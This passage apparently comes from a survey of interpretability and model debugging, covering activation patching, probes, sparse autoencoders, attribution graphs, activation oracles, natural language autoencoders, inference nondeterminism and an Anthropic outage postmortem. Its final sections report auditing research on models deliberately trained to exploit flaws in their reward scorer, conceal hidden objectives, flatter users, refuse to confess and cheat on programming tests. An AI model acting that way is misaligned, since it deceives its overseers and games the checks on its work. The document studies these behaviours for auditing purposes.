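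An example with two neurons shows how. Suppose the first neuron is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but later layers ignore it. The second neuron is 0 for both landmarks, but if it were active, it would make the model say "Paris". The states are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Take the direction v = (0.71, 0.71), which mixes the two neurons. Then p_A is 0.71 and p_B is −0.71, and the patched state is

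(−1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) ≈ (0, 1).

The second neuron is now active, and the model outputs "Paris". Neither landmark activates this neuron. The patch activated it based on the difference between the landmarks in the first neuron, which has no effect on the output. Copying both neurons from the Eiffel Tower prompt would have given (1, 0), and the model would still have output "Rome".

MLP layers have many directions that don't affect their output. In Llama, the compressing step turns 14,336 activations into 4,096 numbers, so at least 10,240 independent directions have no effect. An automatic search for a direction that changes the answer can easily combine one of these with a dormant direction. Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. A direction in one MLP layer seemed to store the position of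 the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the definition. They attribute the cases that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated.

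The two-neuron example shows why the question is hard to settle. We could also describe the network using the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both distinguish the landmarks and affect the output, but their effects normally cancel. Under this description, the patch changes a real feature, so the effects no longer cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically equivalent, but find it implausible that so many MLP layers would contain pairs of features that cancel perfectly.

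Either way, a patch that changes the answer isn't enough to show how the model normally finds it. A simple check is to patch the whole component as well. If that has no effect, we need more evidence that the model normally uses the direction. Makelov and colleagues found a direction for the position of the names that passed additional tests of its role. They think patches in the residual stream are less likely to mislead in this way than patches inside MLP layers.

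### Huge activations with little content

Some activations are essential to a model but carry almost no information about the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few activations can be 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in entries 1415 and 2533 of the residual stream, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The model's design does not single out these entries, so their role must have come from training.

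The values stay nearly the same whatever the input, so we can't learn much from them about what a particular prompt means. Yet Sun and colleagues describe them as indispensable. The values make attention heads concentrate on the tokens where they occur, which adds a nearly constant amount to the heads' output. They in effect act as a bias, a fixed number that a network adds to a calculation regardless of its input.

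Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace massive activations to a single entry in the input to one MLP block. When this entry exceeds a certain level, the block's output becomes massive. Their explanation fits the gated design, in which a neuron multiplies two input patterns. If one entry dominates both patterns, doubling that entry quadruples the product.

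Such values can also cause ordinary software faults. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that values in Google's Gemma-3 can exceed roughly 65,500, the largest number a common 16-bit format can store. The program then records infinity instead, and further training can fail.

A large effect on the output therefore doesn't show what an activation means. Researchers also have to check whether the effect is specific to certain prompts, as it is for the "an" group. The 17 "always on" neurons that Shilov and colleagues set aside are less specific by definition. Four of them stay active whenever the six "an" neurons pass the sufficiency test, so even this small, well-tested group depends on neurons whose function is unexplained.

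## Do trained reading tools do better than looking at neurons?

Researchers who study individual neurons are limited to the units that training produced. Many researchers instead build tools that read thousands of activations at once and turn them into something easier to use, such as a probability, a list of features, a diagram or a few sentences. These tools can pick up patterns that no single neuron shows, but they can also make mistakes of their own, and a wrong output may look as convincing as a right one.

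### Linear probes

A *linear probe* is a small classifier trained on activations. To test whether a model represents "this text is French", a researcher collects the residual-stream vector h for thousands of texts, labels each text as French or not, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for the French texts and close to 0 for the others. Here w is a direction, and the product w·h measures how far a state points along it. The model itself doesn't change. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding Intermediate Layers Using Linear Classifier Probes*, used such classifiers to compare what different layers make available.

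A probe with 4,096 weights and a constant can almost always separate 4,097 texts perfectly, even if their labels were chosen by coin toss, so testers measure accuracy on new texts. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) added a control in which each word has a random label that is the same wherever it appears. A probe that also does well on these labels may only have memorised which label goes with which word.

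A probe that passes both checks shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Suppose a residual stream has two entries. The first is 1 for a question and −1 for a statement, and the second is 1 for French and −1 for other languages. If the later layers set the logit margin to three times the first entry, a probe that reads the second entry identifies French every time, but changing that entry never affects the output.

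A probe can detect information that a real model doesn't use. For example, French texts contain words such as "nous" and "est", whose embeddings enter the residual stream whether or not the model uses the fact that the text is French. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models on tasks for which properties such as tense were useless, and probes could still detect those properties. To find out whether a model uses what a probe has found, a researcher has to change the state along the probe's direction w and run the remaining layers.

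### Sparse autoencoders

A probe answers only the question its labels define. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, and its designers hoped that it would separate the overlapping directions that superposition predicts. It has two steps:

- f = ReLU(Wh + b)
- h′ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

The first step computes an activation f for each entry in a large dictionary. The second tries to rebuild the model's state h by adding up the entries' directions d, each multiplied by its activation, and a constant vector c. If every direction has length 1, training minimises

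loss = ‖h − h′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which rises with the total activation, and λ sets its weight.

The penalty makes the SAE underestimate how strong features are. Suppose the true state is 3 times one entry's direction, and the SAE gives that entry a strength of f. The loss is then (3 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the SAE gives the feature a strength of 2.8, and it gives zero to any feature weaker than 0.2. Some later SAEs avoid this by limiting the number of active entries instead. The penalty can also lead an SAE to learn a combination where the model has two independent features. Suppose a state contains "red" and "triangle", each with strength 1 and at right angles to the other. Using two separate entries gives a penalty of 2λ, while a single entry for "red triangle" rebuilds the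 state equally well with a penalty of only 1.41λ.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known SAEs, which Anthropic trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The three SAEs had dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, and in each, fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers held it at ten times its highest normal value, Claude wrote that it was the bridge. This shows that the entry's direction can affect the output, though at a strength that never occurs in normal use.

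The SAEs left up to 35 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained. About two thirds of the entries in the largest SAE's dictionary were never active. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found entries for only about 60 per cent of them.

The part of a model's activations that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reproduce affects how well the model predicts text. Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the output of an SAE with 16 million entries. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

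### Tests that lowered expectations for SAEs

Researchers usually judge an SAE by its reconstruction error and by how well a language model can describe its entries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied these measures to SAEs trained on transformers with random weights. These transformers had learned nothing, but their SAEs often scored about as well as those of trained transformers. One likely reason is that random layers still preserve information about the input token, so an entry can respond to a word without reflecting any computation. In the 2026 revision, they conclude that the common measures are useful but insufficient, and recommend random networks as a routine comparison. The same kind of test had earlier shown that some heat maps did not depend on the model.

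*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on two models from Google's Gemma-2 family. SAE entries detected concepts in text with an average AUC of about 0.70. A simpler method reached about 0.94 by using the direction from the average state of texts without the concept to the average state of texts with it. To make a model write about a concept, an ordinary written instruction worked much better than using any SAE to change the model's activations (steering).

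Part of the problem was the choice of entries. AxBench picked them by their automatic labels, and when it used labelled examples instead, the AUC for detection rose above 0.9. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) made a similar point about steering in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*. Some entries respond to a concept in the input but hardly affect the output, and others do the reverse. Removing entries with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective, which brought SAEs close to methods trained with labels. These results support the dictionary's entries more than their labels, because a user who reads only an entry's description can't tell which of the two types it is.

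In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a practical problem, detecting harmful intent in user prompts. They report that ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on types of prompt missing from their training data. Classifiers built from a few SAE entries did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new types. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. The result is convincing for cases where the researcher already knows what to look for and has labels, but it doesn't cover finding things that nobody thought to label, which a probe can't do.

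SAEs are also not clearly better than neurons. Arora and colleagues found that, for subject–verb agreement, circuits made of neurons can be about as small and faithful as circuits made of SAE features.

### Attribution graphs

An SAE lists features at one point in the network. An *attribution graph* is a diagram of how features affect each other and the output on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Tracing* how Anthropic builds one:

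1. Train a *cross-layer transcoder* to imitate the MLP blocks. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, and fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at the values they take.
3. At each layer and position, add an *error term*, the difference between what the MLP block really produced and what the transcoder produced.

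The result is a *replacement model* for that prompt. With attention fixed, each feature's input is the sum of contributions from earlier features, embeddings and error terms. The researchers draw each contribution as an arrow and remove the weak ones.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". One path goes from features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to a feature for sums near 92. Another goes from the final digits 6 and 9 to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they lead to 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one, which doesn't match the traced paths.

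Researchers test a graph by suppressing or strengthening its features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the arrows predict. They need this test because the error terms make the replacement model agree exactly with the original, however poor the transcoder is, so that agreement is no evidence for the graph. Without the error terms, the best transcoder for an 18-layer research model gave the same top token as the original on only half the prompts.

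Error terms also have no incoming arrows. If a feature has an input of 5 and 2 of that comes from error terms, the graph doesn't show what produced that 40 per cent, and an important step could be missing. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended to that position. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

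### The Jacobian lens

The remaining tools translate activations into words. The simplest is the *logit lens*, which multiplies a state from the middle of the network by the output matrix, as though it were the final state. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens works fairly well in late layers but badly in early ones, where the model uses different directions than in the final layer.

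Anthropic's *Jacobian lens* corrects for this difference. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a small change to the state at layer ℓ affects the final state at the same position and at every later one. They average this over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

They then multiply a state by J, rescale it, and apply the output matrix and softmax as usual. This gives a ranked list of tokens that the state makes the model more likely to write, now or later. The averaging is meant to separate a general readiness to mention spiders from whatever the model is doing with spiders in one text. Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens needs no training, because the researchers calculate J directly from the model's gradients.

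One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens shows "spider", a word that is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens also assigns each token a direction, so the researchers could swap the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the state. For example, a state with 5 units of the spider direction and 1 of the ant direction would end up with 1 and 5, with everything else unchanged. The swap changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6.

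Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17 per cent, so the model seems to work out the animal first. If the animal swap worked only because the spider direction contains some of "8" and the ant direction some of "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

On 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected answer 54 per cent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in prompts that asked different things about it. This worked in 76 of 192 cases, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worst. The successful swaps are strong evidence because the researchers ran the real model and its answer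 changed to fit the new word's meaning. The failures are harder to interpret because the model may hold the concept in a form that the lens doesn't capture.

The lens also shows how much irrelevant information a probe can pick up. For 90 such questions, the researchers made a probe direction for the intermediate concept from average states. A few lens directions accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the probe direction's variance, but swapping that part alone changed the answer in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the rest changed it in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the relevant lens readings at their original values.

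The lens can show a correct word that the model doesn't use for the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French" while it read the question. "Spanish" was among the top lens words in every task below.

| Task | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Hugo |
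| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

Eight passages gave the same pattern. The model must represent Spanish somehow to continue the text, but evidently not with the representation in the lens.

The model may have information even when the lens does not show the corresponding word. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right place while the lens showed no numbers. Numbers appeared only when a question required the line length. The few directions that make up a lens reading never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. The lens is also noisy in the first third of the network, and its basic form can show only concepts that fit into a single token. Most of this evidence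 comes from Anthropic's own models, though *J-Space*, an explainer on the Hugging Face website, reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer written questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give it a prompt such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" preceded by placeholder tokens. After the second layer, they add a saved activation v to the oracle's own state h at each placeholder:

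h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

This gives v the same length as h before adding it, so activations from different layers all arrive at a suitable size.

The oracle's training data contained about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks where it had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations.

The best evidence that oracles read activations comes from models trained to keep secrets. One test used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. The prompts did not contain the word, and the oracle had been trained only on the original Gemma, so it could not have learned in training which word was secret. It named the word in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. On a task with secret instructions, the figures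 were 59 and 52 per cent. On two of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle also did at least as well as the best methods that don't use activations. One such method is to have the model complete a sentence beginning "The secret is".

So the oracle can recover information that isn't in the text, but at 21 per cent accuracy, about four in five of its answers were wrong. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, got little use out of oracles on safety-relevant tasks. The paper version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, reports that the answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and that the oracles confidently made things up when pressed for details. Many apparent successes could be explained more simply by *text inversion*, in which an oracle reconstructs the nearby text from the activations and answers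 from that, as any language model could after reading the prompt.

Some of the poor results came from the scoring. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) looked at a task where the oracle had to detect flattery in a model's reasoning. It was right only half the time, because it nearly always answered "No". But the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" separated reasoning with flattery from reasoning without it fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83.

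Bauer and colleagues also trained oracles on harder questions and on several layers at once. A language model wrote the new questions, which asked about the next part of a model's reasoning and were designed to be hard to answer from the earlier text alone. The oracles' score on the team's own benchmark rose from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance, but they still made things up frequently.

Repeated sampling helps a user decide which answers to trust. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers per item and kept an item only if at least eight agreed. This left 19.4 per cent of the items, of which 94.3 per cent were right. Out of 1,000 items, the user would keep 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, and discard about 280 items that a single answer would have got right. Agreement protects less well against text inversion, which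 can produce the same plausible answer every time. When the researchers trained oracles further on particular detection tasks, the oracles consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

### Natural language autoencoders

Unlike an oracle, which can take hints from the question, a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) gets no question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives one activation vector h and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* predicts h from this text alone. Both copies train together to reduce the squared distance between h and the predicted vector.

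The fraction of variance explained is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always producing the average activation, and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This training doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had instructed to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. This alone brought the fraction to between 0.3 and 0.4. The verbalizer thus learned to write like someone describing a model's thoughts, so sounding like such a description is not evidence that an explanation is accurate.

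The explanations seem to carry most of their information through ordinary meaning rather than a private code that the two networks might have developed. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse.

A stronger test is to edit the explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for "grab it", and the explanation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere, rebuilt a vector from each version, and added the difference to the model's state. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and mostly ended with "mouse" or "house". But this worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled. Replacing the state with the vector rebuilt from the edited explanation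 had no effect on Opus 4.6.

In another test, they changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in an explanation about even numbers, and Opus switched from mostly even to mostly odd answers. This is better evidence than the rhyme because the edit contained no answer for the model to repeat. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that even here the text is scored on where it moves the vector, not on whether it is true. A false description that picks out the right region of the space would score just as well. The objection is sound for the reconstruction score but weaker for the edit, since the model's behaviour changed in line with the ordinary meaning of the new word.

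### How often the explanations are wrong

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four NLAs Anthropic has released for open models. A language model split each explanation into claims and checked them against the text the open model had read. Another judge saw only the explanation and answered questions about features of the text, such as its topic or tense, or picked its true continuation from ten candidates. The figures are percentages.

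| Model under study | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Questions about the text right | Continuations right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93 | 79 | 98 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83 | 85 | 97 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76 | 86 | 98 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76 | 83 | 99 |

The two results are consistent because a false detail can still convey the right theme. One text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation contained three other names, all made up, but a reader would still learn from it that the text was about someone's real name.

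A claim counts as unsupported if the text neither states nor implies it, so the NLA's error rates could include some true claims, such as a correct statement about what the model plans to write next. Still, a user can't rely on any single detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, which were more often true in their tests.

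More training doesn't reliably help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. In Lek and colleagues' training runs, unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common as reconstruction improved, though less so in a variant trained with a richer reward. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a revised method that makes fewer false claims, but finds that longer training improves some abilities while others stall or decline.

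*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether the reconstructor could distinguish true explanations from false ones. The reconstructor ranked an activation's own explanation above explanations of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent text that differed in one false claim, it ranked the original higher only 60.2 per cent of the time, which is compatible with chance (35 comparisons, standard error 6.7 points). The test also treats the verbalizer's own explanation as the true one. Given the error rates above, many of these explanations probably contained false claims too, which would make the comparison less informative.

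All these figures concern claims about the text, which anyone can check. Users care more about claims such as "the model suspects a test", for which no correct answer is known. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether such claims become more or less common when they should. The claims became more common when the researchers pushed Opus 4.6's activations towards "this is a test", and tended to become rarer when they made test prompts more realistic.

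That is reasonable evidence that the claims reflect something real in the model, but it doesn't give an error rate. In one evaluation, Opus sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, and the NLA detected this suspicion less often than a reader of the text would have. This is partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens per answer, but even the explanations for tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

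### Tools compared on the same task

Few experiments compare several tools on the same task. In one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers. Agents with an NLA could find this underlying cause without seeing any training data. SAEs didn't reliably help in any set-up. They revealed separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

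The verbalizer in this experiment started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so it had learned the same hidden facts and might have produced them from its own weights. But NLAs that read a later layer also started as copies of that model and did not mention the scoring program, which suggests this is not the whole explanation. The secret-word test gives cleaner evidence on this point, because its oracle came from a model that had never learned the secret.

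*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a harder test, in which a predictor reads a conversation and estimates whether a given change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The predictor can also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. According to *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), Karvonen and colleagues found that such tools added nothing to these predictions beyond what the model's written reasoning provided. Neither comparison included a predictor or an agent that worked with labelled neurons, so no direct comparison has yet shown that the tools that produce sentences do better than neurons.

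## What does debugging such a model involve?

When an ordinary program crashes, the computer can print a stack trace, a list of the functions running at the time, usually with line numbers. The programmer goes to the line, finds an error such as a division by zero, and corrects it. When a language model gives a wrong answer, the software has normally done every multiplication as written, and a stack trace would list the same functions as it would for a right answer.

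The fault may lie in the training data, the training procedure, the software that serves the model to users, or the prompt. Engineers have to reproduce the failure, shrink the input to the tokens that trigger it, and work out whether the software caused it or the model learned it. If the model learned it, they try to locate the cause inside the network, make a change, and check what else it affected.

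### Reproducing the failure

A failure that occurs in one run may not occur in the next. One reason is sampling, which makes the choice of each token partly random. A tester can switch it off by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding). Even then, identical prompts often give different answers.

The cause is partly rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

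Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes the varying order of additions to batch size. A server processes many users' requests together, and the software divides up its sums differently depending on how many there are. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different logits at busy and quiet times, although no information passes between the requests. Many engineers assume that the order varies because a graphics processor's many cores finish at unpredictable times, but the paper rejects this explanation because the usual calculation from prompt to logits doesn't depend on which core finishes first.

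The lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each. The most common answer occurred 78 times, so two random runs would match at most 8 per cent of the time. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Rounding presumably changes the chosen token only where the top two logits are nearly equal, but a long answer can contain several such places.

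When the lab changed the software to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds instead of 26, about 62 per cent longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 per cent for its own version.

People who use a company's model over the internet usually can't make this change, so they have to measure how often a prompt fails. If it fails in 10 per cent of runs, a tester needs 29 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure. Ten clean runs after a repair are weak evidence that it worked, because they would occur 35 per cent of the time without any repair.

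### Shrinking the input

Once the failure recurs often enough to measure, the tester can delete parts of the prompt, keeping each deletion if the failure still occurs. If a single token in a 1,000-token prompt is responsible, repeatedly halving the prompt finds it in about ten tests, or 290 runs if each test takes 29 runs.

Halving the prompt doesn't work if the failure needs two tokens that are far apart, such as an instruction at the beginning and a name at the end. Neither half fails on its own, so the tester has to remove smaller pieces. Attribution scores can suggest where to start cutting, but the tester has to run the shortened prompt to see whether it still fails. If it does, it may be failing for a different reason, because deleting text also shifts the positions of the remaining tokens.

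A short prompt also makes the later steps easier. Cutting a prompt from 1,000 tokens to 10 reduces the record of Llama-3.1-8B's internal state from about 1.1 billion numbers to 6 million.

### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

Engineers can check for software faults by running the same tokens through the same weights on different software or hardware. If the logits differ by more than rounding can explain, at least one of the programs is wrong. A program is also wrong if the logits agree but greedy decoding picks a token that isn't the most probable one. If every version gives the same bad answer, the likely causes are the prompt and what the model learned.

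Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a case where software faults made Claude's answers worse. Users began to complain in early August 2025. At first the complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, but by late August they were frequent and persistent enough for the company to investigate. It found three separate faults that overlapped in time.

| Fault | Start | Symptoms | Models affected | First fix |
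|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router sent requests to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers, often for a whole conversation | Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
| Wrong configuration on some servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| Compiler error in the choice of tokens | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) | Good answers on one request and bad ones on the next | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September |

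The first fault sent some short requests to servers meant for prompts of up to a million tokens. It affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to those servers. The share peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people had a bad experience throughout while others noticed nothing.

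The third fault had a longer history. Before sampling, Claude's software discards the least likely tokens and keeps those whose probabilities add up to, say, 0.99. The models are spread over many chips, so finding the most likely tokens requires comparing results across chips. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround.

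In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding another error. A fast, approximate routine for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The failure could also depend on which operations ran before the routine and whether debugging tools were switched on.

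This routine runs after the model has computed its logits, so someone who examined the neurons would probably have found nothing wrong. The engineers wrote a short program that reproduced the error on Google's TPU chips. The same program gave correct results on ordinary processors, which suggested that the fault was in the software for the TPUs.

Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it could still answer a test question correctly, and partly because the evaluations were noisy. If misrouted requests were 20 percentage points less accurate, misrouting 0.8 per cent of requests would lower average accuracy by 0.16 points. The standard error on a 1,000-question test with 80 per cent accuracy is about 1.3 points, so the drop would have been too small to notice even if the test had run on the affected servers.

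Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The symptoms differed between platforms, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine change. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), didn't list Opus 3 as affected until 12 September, more than two weeks after the third fault began. The faults came to light more through users' reports than through benchmarks. The company has since added a test for unexpected characters and says it will run quality evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use.

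A software error during training can also leave a lasting error in the model's weights. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The program that generated the answers and the one that updated the weights calculated slightly different probabilities. Without a correction for this difference, the reward collapsed partway through training. Training went smoothly with the correction, or when the two programs calculated identical probabilities. Running a model damaged this way on different hardware would not reveal the cause, because its bad answers would be the same everywhere.

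### Searching for a hidden objective

To test whether looking inside a model helps to find learned faults, researchers plant a fault and ask others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three of them discovered the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*.

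Four teams are too few to show which tools mattered, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore replaced the people with AI agents. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools solved the game in 13 per cent of attempts. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. Much of this gain may come from making more attempts. If four independent agents each have a 13 per cent chance of success, at least one of them succeeds 43 per cent of the time.

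In one successful run, the agent used interpretability tools to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this in conversation. Anthropic found that both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data, which needs no access to the network's activations, were key to winning. But developers also used this game to improve the agents, so the success rates may overstate how well they would do on an unfamiliar model.

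Sheshadri and colleagues compared more tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been trained further not to confess to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could make ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success.

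| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Honesty steering (changes activations) | 22.3 |
| Prefilling, with an assistant model writing varied prompts | 51.6 |
| Generating the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2 |
| Continuing plain text, with the same help | 58.0 |

Prefilling means writing the beginning of the model's answer for it. The three best tools don't need access to activations. Tools that do need it, such as SAEs and activation oracles, raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 per cent on one group of models. On models trained more strongly not to confess, they did slightly worse on average than chat alone.

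One hidden behaviour was scepticism towards laws on AI. In one set-up, the agent discovered it in one of 16 runs with chat alone. With tools that read the model's internal state, it succeeded in eight runs using an SAE and 14 using an activation oracle. It succeeded in 15 runs with either assisted prefilling or assisted text continuation, which are simpler methods.

An agent can also see the right evidence and fail to use it. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers needed to pass the tests. The SAE showed features for the format of programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

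The results depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Having the model continue plain text succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, probably because the models reproduced parts of those documents. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on chat by more than about two percentage points. When a fault arises by accident in ordinary training, there may be no such documents for the model to reproduce.

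The easiest check is to read what the model writes about its reasons. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender and age in models for clinical questions. The more often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning, the more often auditors without internal tools succeeded, with a correlation of 0.79. This method is weakest for models that leave out the real reason.

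### Tracing bad answers to SAE entries

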